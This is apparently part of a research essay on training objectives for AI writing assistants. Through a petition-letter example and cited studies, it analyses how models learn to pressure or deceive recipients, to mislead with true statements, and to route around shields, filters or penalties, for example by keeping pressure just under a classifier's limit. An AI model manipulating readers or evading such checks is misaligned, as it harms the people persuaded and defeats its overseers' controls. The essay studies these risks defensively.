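The simplest way to protect the neighbour is to add their opinion of the street closure to the delicate state, which already includes the user's opinion of the draft. The developer then scores each letter as if the neighbour's opinion followed its default course. This removes the assistant's incentive to pressure the neighbour, but also its incentive to give them good reasons.

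In the petition example, a draft earned 2 points for quality plus 10 times the chance of a signature. Suppose the default is the ineffective draft, which only mentions the petition. The score then uses the opinion the neighbour would have had after reading the default draft, so the chance of signing counts as 0.10 whatever the assistant writes.

| Draft | Actual chance of signing | Score with the neighbour's opinion unprotected | Score with it held at the default |
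|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| H (honest) | 0.30 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| M (pressuring) | 0.45 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

M no longer has an advantage over H, but H also no longer has an advantage over a letter that barely argues. The assistant has no reason to mention who will notice a missing signature or to look up the council's traffic count.

When all drafts score the same, training doesn't push the model toward any of them, so whether the assistant writes H depends on what it learned earlier and what the user asks for. A user who wants "the most persuasive letter you can write" may well get M. A small difference elsewhere in the reward can also break the tie. If the quality check gave M 2.1 points because its warning made livelier reading, M would win by 3.1 to 3.0.

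Choosing another default doesn't break the tie. With H as the default, all three drafts score 5. But the default affects the value of anything that makes signing easier without changing the neighbour's mind. Suppose a tear-off slip raises the chance of signing by half, whatever the neighbour thinks of the closure. With the ineffective default, the slip raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.15 and adds 0.5 points. With H as the default, it raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.45 and adds 1.5 points. A developer who chooses H assumes that the neighbour is well informed, but the assistant still has no reason to inform anyone.

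### The war game and the betting game

The same thing happened in one of the two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund. The paper compares a path-specific objective with a shield, which rejects an unsafe policy and keeps a safe one instead. It describes each game with a causal graph like the diagrams above, but with two players.

In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees the action and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

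A weak signaller that honestly retreats is attacked and gets 1 point. If it defends, the target takes it for strong and it gets 2, so it does best to always defend. The target does best to attack only if the signaller retreats, since nine in ten signallers that defend are strong. On average, bluffing raises the signaller's score from 2.8 to 2.9 points a game and lowers the target's by 0.1.

To decide whether this counts as deception, the researchers use definitions that refer only to behaviour:

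- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. Intuitively, if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would not mind switching to the alternative.

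The target counts as believing that the bluffing signaller is strong, because the target holds back but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller intends this, because a weak signaller would rather retreat and collect the extra point if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller doesn't share the target's false belief, so the bluff meets the paper's definition of deception.

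For the path-specific version, the researchers delete the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's, give the target a fixed pattern of behaviour that ignores the signaller, and train the signaller in this altered game. The signaller can no longer affect whether it gets the 2 points for avoiding an attack. It can still earn 1 point for the action that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

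In the betting game, a sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2, all equally likely) and announces a number to a bettor, who tries to bet on the true one. The sender usually gains when the bet is right. But in one game out of ten, it gains more if the bettor picks the next number up, with 0 following 2, and the sender can tell which games these are. Its best policy is to tell the truth except in those games. The bettor should still trust the sender, because following it is right 90% of the time, while guessing is right only a third of the time.

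Here the sender can earn points only through the bettor. Once the researchers delete the arrow between the two decisions, nothing the sender announces affects its score. Every policy then scores equally well, so the sender learns nothing and the bettor loses a useful source of information. The petition letter has the same structure, apart from the points for quality and conveniences such as the slip.

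### How the shield works

The shield leaves the arrow in place and checks what the agent does with it. It works during training and judges whole policies, not single announcements:

1. The researchers start with a reference policy that they know is safe.
2. The algorithm goes through the possible settings of the game, such as each combination of true number and payoff, and calculates the best policy.
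3. It checks that policy against the reference in every setting. The policy fails if it is deceptive, by the paper's definition, in any of them.
4. A policy that passes becomes the new reference. If it fails, the old reference stays.

| Method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive; highest reward | Deceptive; highest reward |
| Path-specific objective | Honest; best reward an honest policy can get | Not deceptive; lower reward, because the sender learns nothing |
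| Shield | Honest; best reward an honest policy can get | Honest; best reward an honest policy can get |

The shield's advantage comes entirely from the betting game, since the two methods did equally well in the war game. But the betting game is the better model of persuasion. A shielded assistant could earn points by convincing the neighbour, as long as it didn't invent an accident to do it.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* keeps the listener's beliefs in the training objective in another way, by comparing them with the truth. In one of its tasks, a model plays a seller describing a house to a buyer. After each of the seller's turns, another model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house, and the gap between those beliefs and the facts is called "belief misalignment". Training to reduce this gap lowered deception by 77.6% compared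 with other instruction-tuned models, though the buyers were simulated. The paper also tests an older measure, which counts any change in the listener's beliefs, and notes that it can't distinguish a correction from a deception. A path-specific objective that covers the neighbour's opinion has the same limitation.

Both methods target falsehood, so neither would necessarily stop M. If people on the street will notice who hasn't signed, M leaves the neighbour with no false belief, and the shielded assistant would choose M over H because M scores 6.5 points and H scores 5.

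### From toy games to letters

Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step and is simple enough to work out the best policy on paper. The second player's policy is fixed, which the researchers justify by making the chances to gain from deception rare enough that trust remains the best response. A neighbour who had received several misleading letters might stop trusting any letters, and experiments with a fixed second player can't show what an assistant would learn in that case.

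Checking every setting is easy in the war game, which has two, and the betting game, which has six. If the effect of a letter depended on just 20 yes-or-no facts about the neighbour and the street, there would be more than a million settings to check. The researchers suggest checking a random sample in larger problems, but a sample can miss the one setting in which a policy deceives. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether it will reliably move from there to a good one. The ineffective draft might serve as a starting point for letters, but an assistant that never improved on it would be useless.

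*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a shield for language-model agents that use software tools. The shield sits between the model and a file system. It tracks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory, and permits an action only if the chance of irreversible harm stays within a set limit. When it blocks an action, the model may try again, and after the fourth refusal in a row a human takes over. The shield estimates the risks from logs of earlier runs, and its guarantee holds for any model. In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights language models, there were no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

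The guarantee depends on the chosen facts and the type of action capturing everything that matters about what happens next. This is plausible for a file system, where deleting a file has the same result however the model words its reasons. But "send the neighbour a letter" is too broad a type of action, because the effect depends on the wording and the reader. The shield would also need logs that record when a letter had harmed someone's beliefs, and an ordinary log records at most whether they signed.

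*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that no existing way of verifying an agent's behaviour is at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in meaning and able to preserve usefulness. It also reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after a system blocks the first. An assistant blocked from writing "people will notice who hasn't signed" could instead write "I'd hate for anyone to think you don't care". Checking whole policies, as Sahbane and colleagues did, would avoid this problem in principle, but it is much harder than checking single sentences.

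### Whether the reward depends on the recipient at all

Treating the neighbour's opinion as a delicate state changes the scores only if the reward depends on how the neighbour actually reacts. It does in the petition example, because the points are awarded after the neighbour decides. It also would for an assistant that writes to donors and is trained on what they give.

*ToMAP* (2025), the plainest published case, uses the change in the listener's agreement as the reward. The reward for an increase is its share of the largest increase still possible, so moving agreement from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. If a developer held the listener's belief at its default course, every argument would earn the same reward, and the persuader would learn as little as the sender in the betting game. In El and Zou's experiment, where the audience's choices determined which messages the models trained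 on, misleading messages increased despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. This gives developers a reason to change the reward instead of relying on instructions.

Many drafts get their score before any recipient sees them. A human rater, or a model trained on such ratings, reads the letter and judges how good it is. If the task is to persuade, part of that judgment will be a guess about whether the letter would work. The reward then follows a different chain:

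letter → rater's guess about the neighbour → reward

The neighbour's actual opinion does not affect any step in this chain. Suppose the rater guesses that the chance of getting a signature is 0.10 for the ineffective draft, 0.25 for H and 0.40 for M, and the reward is again 2 points plus 10 times that chance.

| Draft | Reward from the neighbour's decision | The same, with the neighbour's opinion held at the default | Reward from the rater's guess | The same, with the neighbour's opinion held at the default |
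|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| H (honest) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| M (pressuring) | 6.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With the rater, protecting the neighbour's opinion changes nothing, and the assistant still learns to write M. There was no control incentive over that opinion to remove, just as there is none when a user rates a draft before delivering it.

The rater's guess may also be wrong. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a high rating doesn't confirm that a message changes minds. An assistant that trains on such ratings learns to write what raters find persuasive, so M may be more or less effective on the neighbour than it appears.

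Ratings do have one advantage for the recipient over signatures, which show only that the letter worked. If the developer's instructions ask for it, a rater can read M, recognise the pressure and mark the letter down.

### When a prediction replaces the reader

Companies can also train a model to predict recipients' reactions and use its predictions as the reward for a writing model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with a tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The advertiser is the user and the person who sees the ad is the recipient. Using pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, Meta trained a reward model to prefer the ad that a larger share of viewers had clicked. Meta then trained the writing model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. In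 a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers in early 2024, those with the new tool had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with a version trained to imitate curated ads.

While the writing model trains, no live reader reacts to its drafts. The reward model scores them using preferences from past readers, which don't change with each new ad. The path test therefore finds no control incentive over a current reader's beliefs, even though the training is meant to get more readers to respond.

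Everitt and colleagues recommend replacing real clicks with predicted ones to stop a recommendation system from manipulating its users' opinions. But the predictor must estimate what each user would click if earlier posts had not affected their opinions. They suggest training the predictor on posts that each user sees on their own.

That condition can make sense for recommendations, because a post can appeal to opinions a person already has, but it makes little sense for a letter meant to change an opinion. A predictor trained on signatures learns which letters change people's minds, even if each person in the data received only one. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly trained the reward model to predict belief change. If such a predictor had to ignore changes of opinion, it would have nothing left to predict, and the drafts would again get the same score.

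The separation from real readers may not last either. If a company regularly retrains its predictor on reactions to the model's own messages, those reactions affect later rewards, so over several rounds of training the model can gain reward by changing recipients' beliefs. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent could again learn harmful multi-step plans when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes. Raters who hear which letters got signatures could cause a similar problem.

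### Influence without an incentive

An assistant with no incentive to change the neighbour's mind can still change it, so Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence more broadly in their 2024 framework. Their example is a system rewarded only for acting at random. Changing the user's preferences would not increase its reward, but if training succeeds, its random actions will change them anyway. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence, while under Everitt and colleagues' definition it would be a side effect. The broader definition fits the assistant that trains on raters' guesses, because the better it does by its own objective, the more neighbours' minds it will probably change.

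Removing the narrower incentive helps when a system has another way to earn its reward. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) gives the example of a site that suggests five posts, one at a time, to a user who leaves as soon as they don't click on one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but that click makes them so interested in pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so ordinary training favours pandas. A system that ignores its own effect on the user's interests calculates only 0.66 clicks for the pandas, so it shows cats. The commenter also points out that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whichever posts the system chooses. An assistant that drafts persuasive letters is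 nearly in that situation, because a letter succeeds only if it changes the neighbour's opinion.

The designers may also protect the wrong thing. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one with an expensive mace. The new player loses, decides that the mace is the best weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But watching the mace also teaches the player how to use it, and in the system's data the player's ranking and skill always change together. A system that predicts purchases from the player's skill will fit the data just as well, and will keep matching new players with mace owners.

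In the letter example, the designers might hold the neighbour's opinion of the closure at its default but overlook how awkward the neighbour feels about refusing. If letters like M usually change both, the system can predict signatures from the awkwardness alone, and M earns its extra points again. Adding awkwardness to the delicate state would fix this, but the system could use guilt, gratitude or fear of gossip in the same way. If the designers protected all of these, the tie would return.

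The most serious difficulty is with the assumption that the delicate state is stable, because it covers only influence that isn't aimed at that state. Farquhar and colleagues explain this limit by distinguishing safety from security. Making people type a repository's name before deleting it improves safety, because few will then delete one by accident, but it doesn't improve security, because an intruder can type the name too. A secret password protects against both accidents and intruders. Their method suits things that are safe but not secure, where it is enough to make sure the system isn't trying to do harm.

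The neighbour's opinion also needs protection, because the user is trying to change it. The user asks for the letter, chooses the draft and decides who receives it, so the influence is deliberate even if the assistant has no stake in the result. Neighbours can think critically about the letter, as they can about one the user writes without help, but removing the assistant's incentive to change their beliefs adds little to that protection.

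The user can also break the tie by choosing among drafts. Suppose an assistant with no preference among the three kinds of draft picks one at random each time. A user who asks for one letter gets M a third of the time, but one who asks for three and sends the most forceful ends up sending M about 70% of the time. Meta's tool has this kind of selection built in. Advertisers can choose up to five versions of an ad, and the delivery system then shows the ones that perform best.

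The simple repair still does some good. Under the ordinary objective, the assistant would write M every time, and training would reward it for finding stronger forms of pressure that no user had thought of. Protecting the neighbour's opinion removes that reward, provided the reward depended on the neighbour's reaction. But it also makes the assistant less useful to users who want to persuade a neighbour honestly, and users willing to use pressure can still get M by asking for it.

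## Allowing persuasion by reasons while blocking pressure and deceit

Holding the neighbour's whole opinion at its default removes the reward for H along with the reward for M. A developer could instead protect the neighbour from only some of the ways a letter can influence them. The objective would count a signature if the neighbour signed because of the traffic count, but not if they signed out of fear of being noticed. The developer would have to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable and then decide whether to ignore the effects of the others, penalise them or reject drafts that use them.

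### Routes from the letter to the signature

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) set out what those routes might be in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. The paper covers text that one person can send to another word for word, such as a message asking people to vote for a party, so it also covers the petition letter. It lists six mechanisms of AI persuasion and ranks them by how likely each is to harm the reader's ability to reason. The examples in the last column are invented.

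| Mechanism | Risk | In the petition letter |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | An accident that never happened |
| Manipulative strategies, such as guilt, threats and social pressure | Higher | A warning that people will notice who hasn't signed |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Praise for the neighbour's garden before the request |
| Giving the AI human traits | Intermediate | Hardly arises, since the letter comes from the user |
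| Altering how the choice looks | Intermediate | Leaving out the drawbacks of the closure |
| Personalisation | Lower | Writing about road safety to a family with children |

Personalisation ranks lowest because choosing arguments that matter to the reader does not weaken their reasoning. But it can make the other mechanisms more effective, as when a frightening message is sent to an anxious person.

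The ranking concerns harm from the process of persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues consider easier to act on than harm from the outcome. Persuading people to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can't judge that outcome without knowing the reader, but can often spot a guilt trip in the text itself.

However, a letter can persuade only by acceptable means and still leave its reader worse off. In their example, good reasons persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. H could likewise persuade the neighbour to support a closure that makes it harder for the neighbour's parent to visit.

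The routes also overlap. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. Even one sentence can both give a reason and apply pressure. "Thirty of the forty households have signed" is evidence that people who know the street like the plan, and it also makes refusing more awkward.

### Blocking only the pressure route

Suppose the developer can nevertheless separate how much reasons and pressure each add to the chance of a signature. The ineffective draft has a 0.10 chance of getting one. H's reasons add 0.20 to that. M has less room for reasons, so its reasons add only 0.15, but its warning adds 0.20. The table also includes a new draft, C, which combines all of H's reasons with M's warning.

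| Draft | Added by reasons | Added by pressure | Actual chance of signing | Ordinary score | Score with pressure blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| H (honest) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| M (pressuring) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| C (combined) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

To block the pressure route, the developer treats the pressure the neighbour feels as the delicate state, with "no pressure" as the default. M's chance then counts as 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, for a score of 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. H scores higher than both M and the ineffective draft, so the assistant again has a reason to look up the traffic count. This improves on protecting the neighbour's whole opinion.

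But M loses only because its warning took up space that H used for reasons. C gives up no reasons, so it ties with H at 5.0. The objective neither rewards nor penalises pressure, so a user who asks for a forceful letter could easily get C. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding an incentive, and the real neighbour still feels the pressure.

The calculation also requires knowing how the neighbour would have responded to M's reasons without M's warning, and no neighbour ever reads that letter.

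### Penalising influence

Instead of hiding the incentive, a developer can charge the assistant for influence. The simplest version penalises any change in the neighbour's belief, which avoids having to separate the routes. If the rise in the chance of signing stands for the change in belief, and the penalty is λ points per unit of change, the score is

2 + 10 × (0.10 + change) − λ × change = 3 + (10 − λ) × change.

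The change is 0 for the ineffective draft, 0.20 for H and 0.35 for M.

| Draft | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| H (honest) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| M (pressuring) | 4.75 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

When λ is below 10, changing the neighbour's mind raises a draft's score, so the assistant writes the draft that changes it most, which is M (or C, if C were available). When λ is above 10, any change lowers the score, so the ineffective draft scores highest. No value of λ makes H the single best draft.

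H can score highest if the penalty grows faster than the change. If the penalty is 25 times the square of the change, H scores 4.0, M about 3.4 and the ineffective draft 3.0. But H scores highest only because it moves the neighbour by a moderate amount. A threat that raised the chance by 0.20 would score as well as H, and a letter with better reasons that raised it by 0.35 would score no better than M.

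Penalising all influence would also defeat the purpose of teaching software, such as Carroll and colleagues' example of a system that chooses maths exercises.

Penalising only pressure works better. Blocking the pressure route has the same effect as deducting the 10 points that each unit of pressure earns. If the developer deducts 15 points per unit instead, H keeps its 5.0 points while C falls to 4.0 and M to 3.5. To put this into practice, El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise manipulative language and using it as a reward model. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers that detect fearmongering, scapegoating and attempts to set groups against each other.

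### Rejecting drafts that use too much pressure

The same classifier could act as a shield that filters finished drafts, like the one in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, but with a limit on pressure instead of a check for deception. If the shield rejects any draft in which pressure adds more than 0.05 to the chance of a signature, M and C both fail and H wins. The limit should be above zero, because a neighbour's request is always a little awkward to refuse.

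If the assistant still earns the ordinary reward, it will learn to write drafts with pressure close to the shield's limit. A draft with all of H's reasons and 0.04 of pressure passes the shield and scores 5.4, more than H. Also blocking the pressure route would remove that gain, because both drafts would then score 5.0.

The two methods work well together. Blocking the route keeps training from rewarding the assistant for finding kinds of pressure the shield misses, and the shield stops a user from getting C by asking for it. This combination looks the most promising of the designs so far, although errors in measuring pressure would weaken both parts.

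### How much persuasion depends on pressure

Users will lose little from a rule against pressure if messages can persuade mainly through reasons. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence that they can. The researchers asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a model argue against it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows the main versions.

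| Version | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts and reasoning differed detectably from the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, which suggests the result could apply to letters too.

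Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for persuading by reasons, because the evidence usually strongly supports one side. Akbulut and colleagues tested pressure more directly, on public policies. They told one version of a model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, and gave another version the same goal without that instruction. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions did better than static information cards at strengthening people's views and getting them to agree to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other.

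People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting.

M's 0.20 from pressure may therefore be too high for a message from a machine or a stranger, but perhaps not for a letter from a neighbour. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that peer pressure doesn't directly apply to an AI system, because the system can't belong to anyone's peer group. But the user does belong to the neighbour's peer group, and can see who hasn't signed the petition.

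### A rule of true claims only

The obvious rule against deceit is to allow only true claims. Its value depends on how much it weakens persuasion for bad causes and how much it preserves for good ones. *Levers* linked persuasiveness with inaccuracy but didn't test what happens when a model must stick to the truth.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did test it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and in the third, the model's instructions required accurate and truthful arguments.

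| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, so on average people's own judgment did not favor the truth. The instruction cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds but left the model about as persuasive when arguing against the theories, which suggests that requiring accuracy does little to hinder users whose case is sound.

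The two-thirds figure probably overstates what the rule would do for letters. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to support the theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which pulled the average down. Where the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's.

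A user who asked for a petition letter and got one opposing the petition would discard it before the neighbour could read it. If such drafts had no effect instead of a negative one, the average rise would be roughly 0.85 × 0.64 × 11.9 = 6.5 points, a little over half the original effect.

A developer can also build accuracy into the model instead of relying on an instruction. The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, argued for it in only about a fifth of conversations, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

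Of the three models that complied, Claude had the largest persuasive effect, even though it had the lowest rate of false claims. 41% of its claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. These models differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the evidence from *Levers* that models can persuade without false claims, which limits how much a truth rule can protect readers.

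### True statements that mislead

Costello and colleagues found that a model told to be accurate could still make people more likely to believe conspiracy theories, even though fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false. Under that instruction, belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A model can imply something false by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out their context or placing them side by side.

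Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant says that an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but omits its high risks. Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction, and found that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, became more frequent and more harmful.

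That finding points to a risk in adding a truth rule to an objective that still rewards signatures. Once training penalizes false claims, a model can score higher by misleading people with selected facts than by lying, and it may well learn to do so.

A rule against omissions would address only part of the problem. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. For each of 160 decisions, they did this once with neutral instructions and once with an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health plan.

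Even with a goal, the models included about 99% of both kinds of fact. But they put the favourable fact first in about 11 percentage points more of the pairs, and every model's wording shifted towards the goal. In the health plan example, a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network became an "emergency safety net".

The researchers then asked two people to compare the neutral and goal-driven summaries without knowing which was which. They used the 25 pairs with the most distortion and the 25 with the least.

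| Pairs | Goal-driven summary more likely to prompt action | Goal-driven summary gave too favourable an impression |
|---|---|---|
| Most distortion | 80% of judgments | 56% of judgments |
| Least distortion | 50% of judgments | 14% of judgments |

In the low-distortion pairs, the judges often found the goal-driven summary more persuasive but rarely found it misleading. The test was small, but it suggests that people can tell persuasive writing from misleading writing when they have all the facts, which the recipient of a letter usually doesn't.

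A petition letter also differs from a summary that someone reads to make a decision. The neighbour expects the letter to take a side, so requiring equal space for both sides would be too strict. A more reasonable rule would forbid leaving out or disguising a fact that would probably change this reader's decision. For the neighbour, such facts would include whether their parent could still reach the house by car.

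The developer can't enforce such a rule by checking each sentence, because every sentence may be true. Checking the conclusion works for a conspiracy theory, which is usually true or false, but no fact-checker can settle whether a street should close to through traffic. The developer would need a way to judge the whole letter against facts the letter leaves out.

### When emotion is a relevant reason

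A rule that counted only figures and arguments as reasons would ban too much. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell a smoker nothing new but don't seem clearly manipulative. The pictures may make a known danger feel as serious as it is.

A sensible test is whether the feeling fits the facts. Suppose a car hit a child on the street last month. A letter describing the accident will frighten the neighbour, but some fear is appropriate when the danger is real. If it was the only accident in 20 years and the letter implies that accidents keep happening, the letter is fearmongering, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as exaggerating or inventing dangers. One of their examples is treating an isolated incident as a trend.

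Guilt can be relevant too. A neighbour who regularly speeds past the playground may have good reason to feel guilty when a letter mentions the children there. But a letter that makes someone feel guilty just for not signing a petition exploits the feeling, because they have done nothing wrong.

M's warning seems to fail this test even if it is true. Avoiding the disapproval of other people on the street is a reason to sign, but that disapproval has no bearing on whether the closure is a good idea. A neighbour who signs for this reason may still think the plan is a bad one. The accident, by contrast, is directly relevant to the closure.

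This distinction is hard to turn into a filter. A classifier that flags frightening or guilt-inducing language might reject a letter from the injured child's parents and pass a calm letter with misleading statistics. To do better, it would need accurate information about how dangerous the street is.

### Whether the reader would accept the influence

A developer could judge a message by whether its recipient would accept the influence after learning how it worked, rather than by a list of forbidden tactics. This test builds on Carroll and colleagues' account of persuasion, which depends on awareness and assent. They also suggest asking people whether they approve of how a recommendation system has changed them.

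The neighbour would learn that AI wrote the letter, why it used each argument and what it left out. If H had persuaded them, they would have little to object to, because the traffic count is still correct. They would almost certainly object if an invented accident had persuaded them, and probably also if they learned that the letter had hidden a major drawback. A smoker who quit after seeing a graphic warning might well be grateful.

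M shows why the wording of the question matters. After learning how the letter worked, the neighbour might still sign, because people on the street really would notice a missing name. Asking "would you still sign?" exposes deceit but can miss pressure. The question has to be whether the neighbour accepts being persuaded in that way.

No experiment here tested that question directly, but two come close. In *Just the Facts*, one group learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9. Evidence seems to persuade people even when they know the AI is trying to persuade them.

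The other evidence comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who had to undo the false beliefs their experiments had created. After a version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Participants' belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, similar corrections did not reverse the effect of arguments against a theory.

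So influence that relied on falsehood collapsed once people understood it, while influence that moved people toward the evidence lasted. We can't attribute the whole collapse to disclosure, because the second conversation also included new arguments against the theory.

The scores also depend on how the objective uses the test. If it just ignores signatures that the neighbour would not endorse, C ties with H again, as it did when the developer blocked the pressure route. If it instead subtracts 10 points for each of these signatures, and only the signatures won by pressure fail the test, H scores 5.0, C 3.0 and M 2.5. The developer could also reject any draft that too many readers would object to.

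People's answers are an imperfect guide. An opponent of the closure might object to any letter that had worked on them, however honest, while someone who enjoys flattery might endorse it. Influence that changes a person's values can also produce its own approval. A recruit to a sect may sincerely endorse the methods that brought them in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that asking for approval doesn't avoid value judgments, and that companies may have an interest in ignoring some of the answers.

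The test is also limited in practice because an assistant can't interview the neighbour before the user delivers the letter. It would have to predict what a person it has never met would say.

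## Estimating how a message will affect someone the assistant never meets

Any design that uses a recipient's belief node needs up to three estimates: what the person believes now, what they would believe under the default, and what they will believe after reading the draft. Language models can predict fairly well which messages will persuade an average reader, but they are much worse at predicting how a message will affect a particular person.

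### The user's description

The easiest source of information about the neighbour is the user, who may know that the neighbour drives to work or has complained about traffic. But the user wants a signature, so they have a motive to describe the neighbour as keener on the closure, or harder to upset, than the neighbour is, and the assistant can't check the description.

Even an accurate description of the person may not help much. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 language models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people and asked them to rate political statements as those people would. The best correlation between a model's ratings and the real ones was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. When the models were then shown other people's ratings, 11 of the 12 shifted their own towards them more consistently than the real participants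 had. A model that does this would probably overestimate how far M's warning about other people on the street would sway the neighbour.

Giving a model more detail about a person improves its predictions only slightly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to over 500 questions. Across 164 new outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with their humans' answers, compared with about 0.15 for models given only 14 demographic facts. The two did equally well on a measure of how close each answer was to the real one.

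### Predicting how far a belief will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict a change of belief. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations. Participants in the US and UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or in the participant's interest. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

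Four models then read each transcript and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance, but the typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. Without personal data, Llama overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average and GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models.

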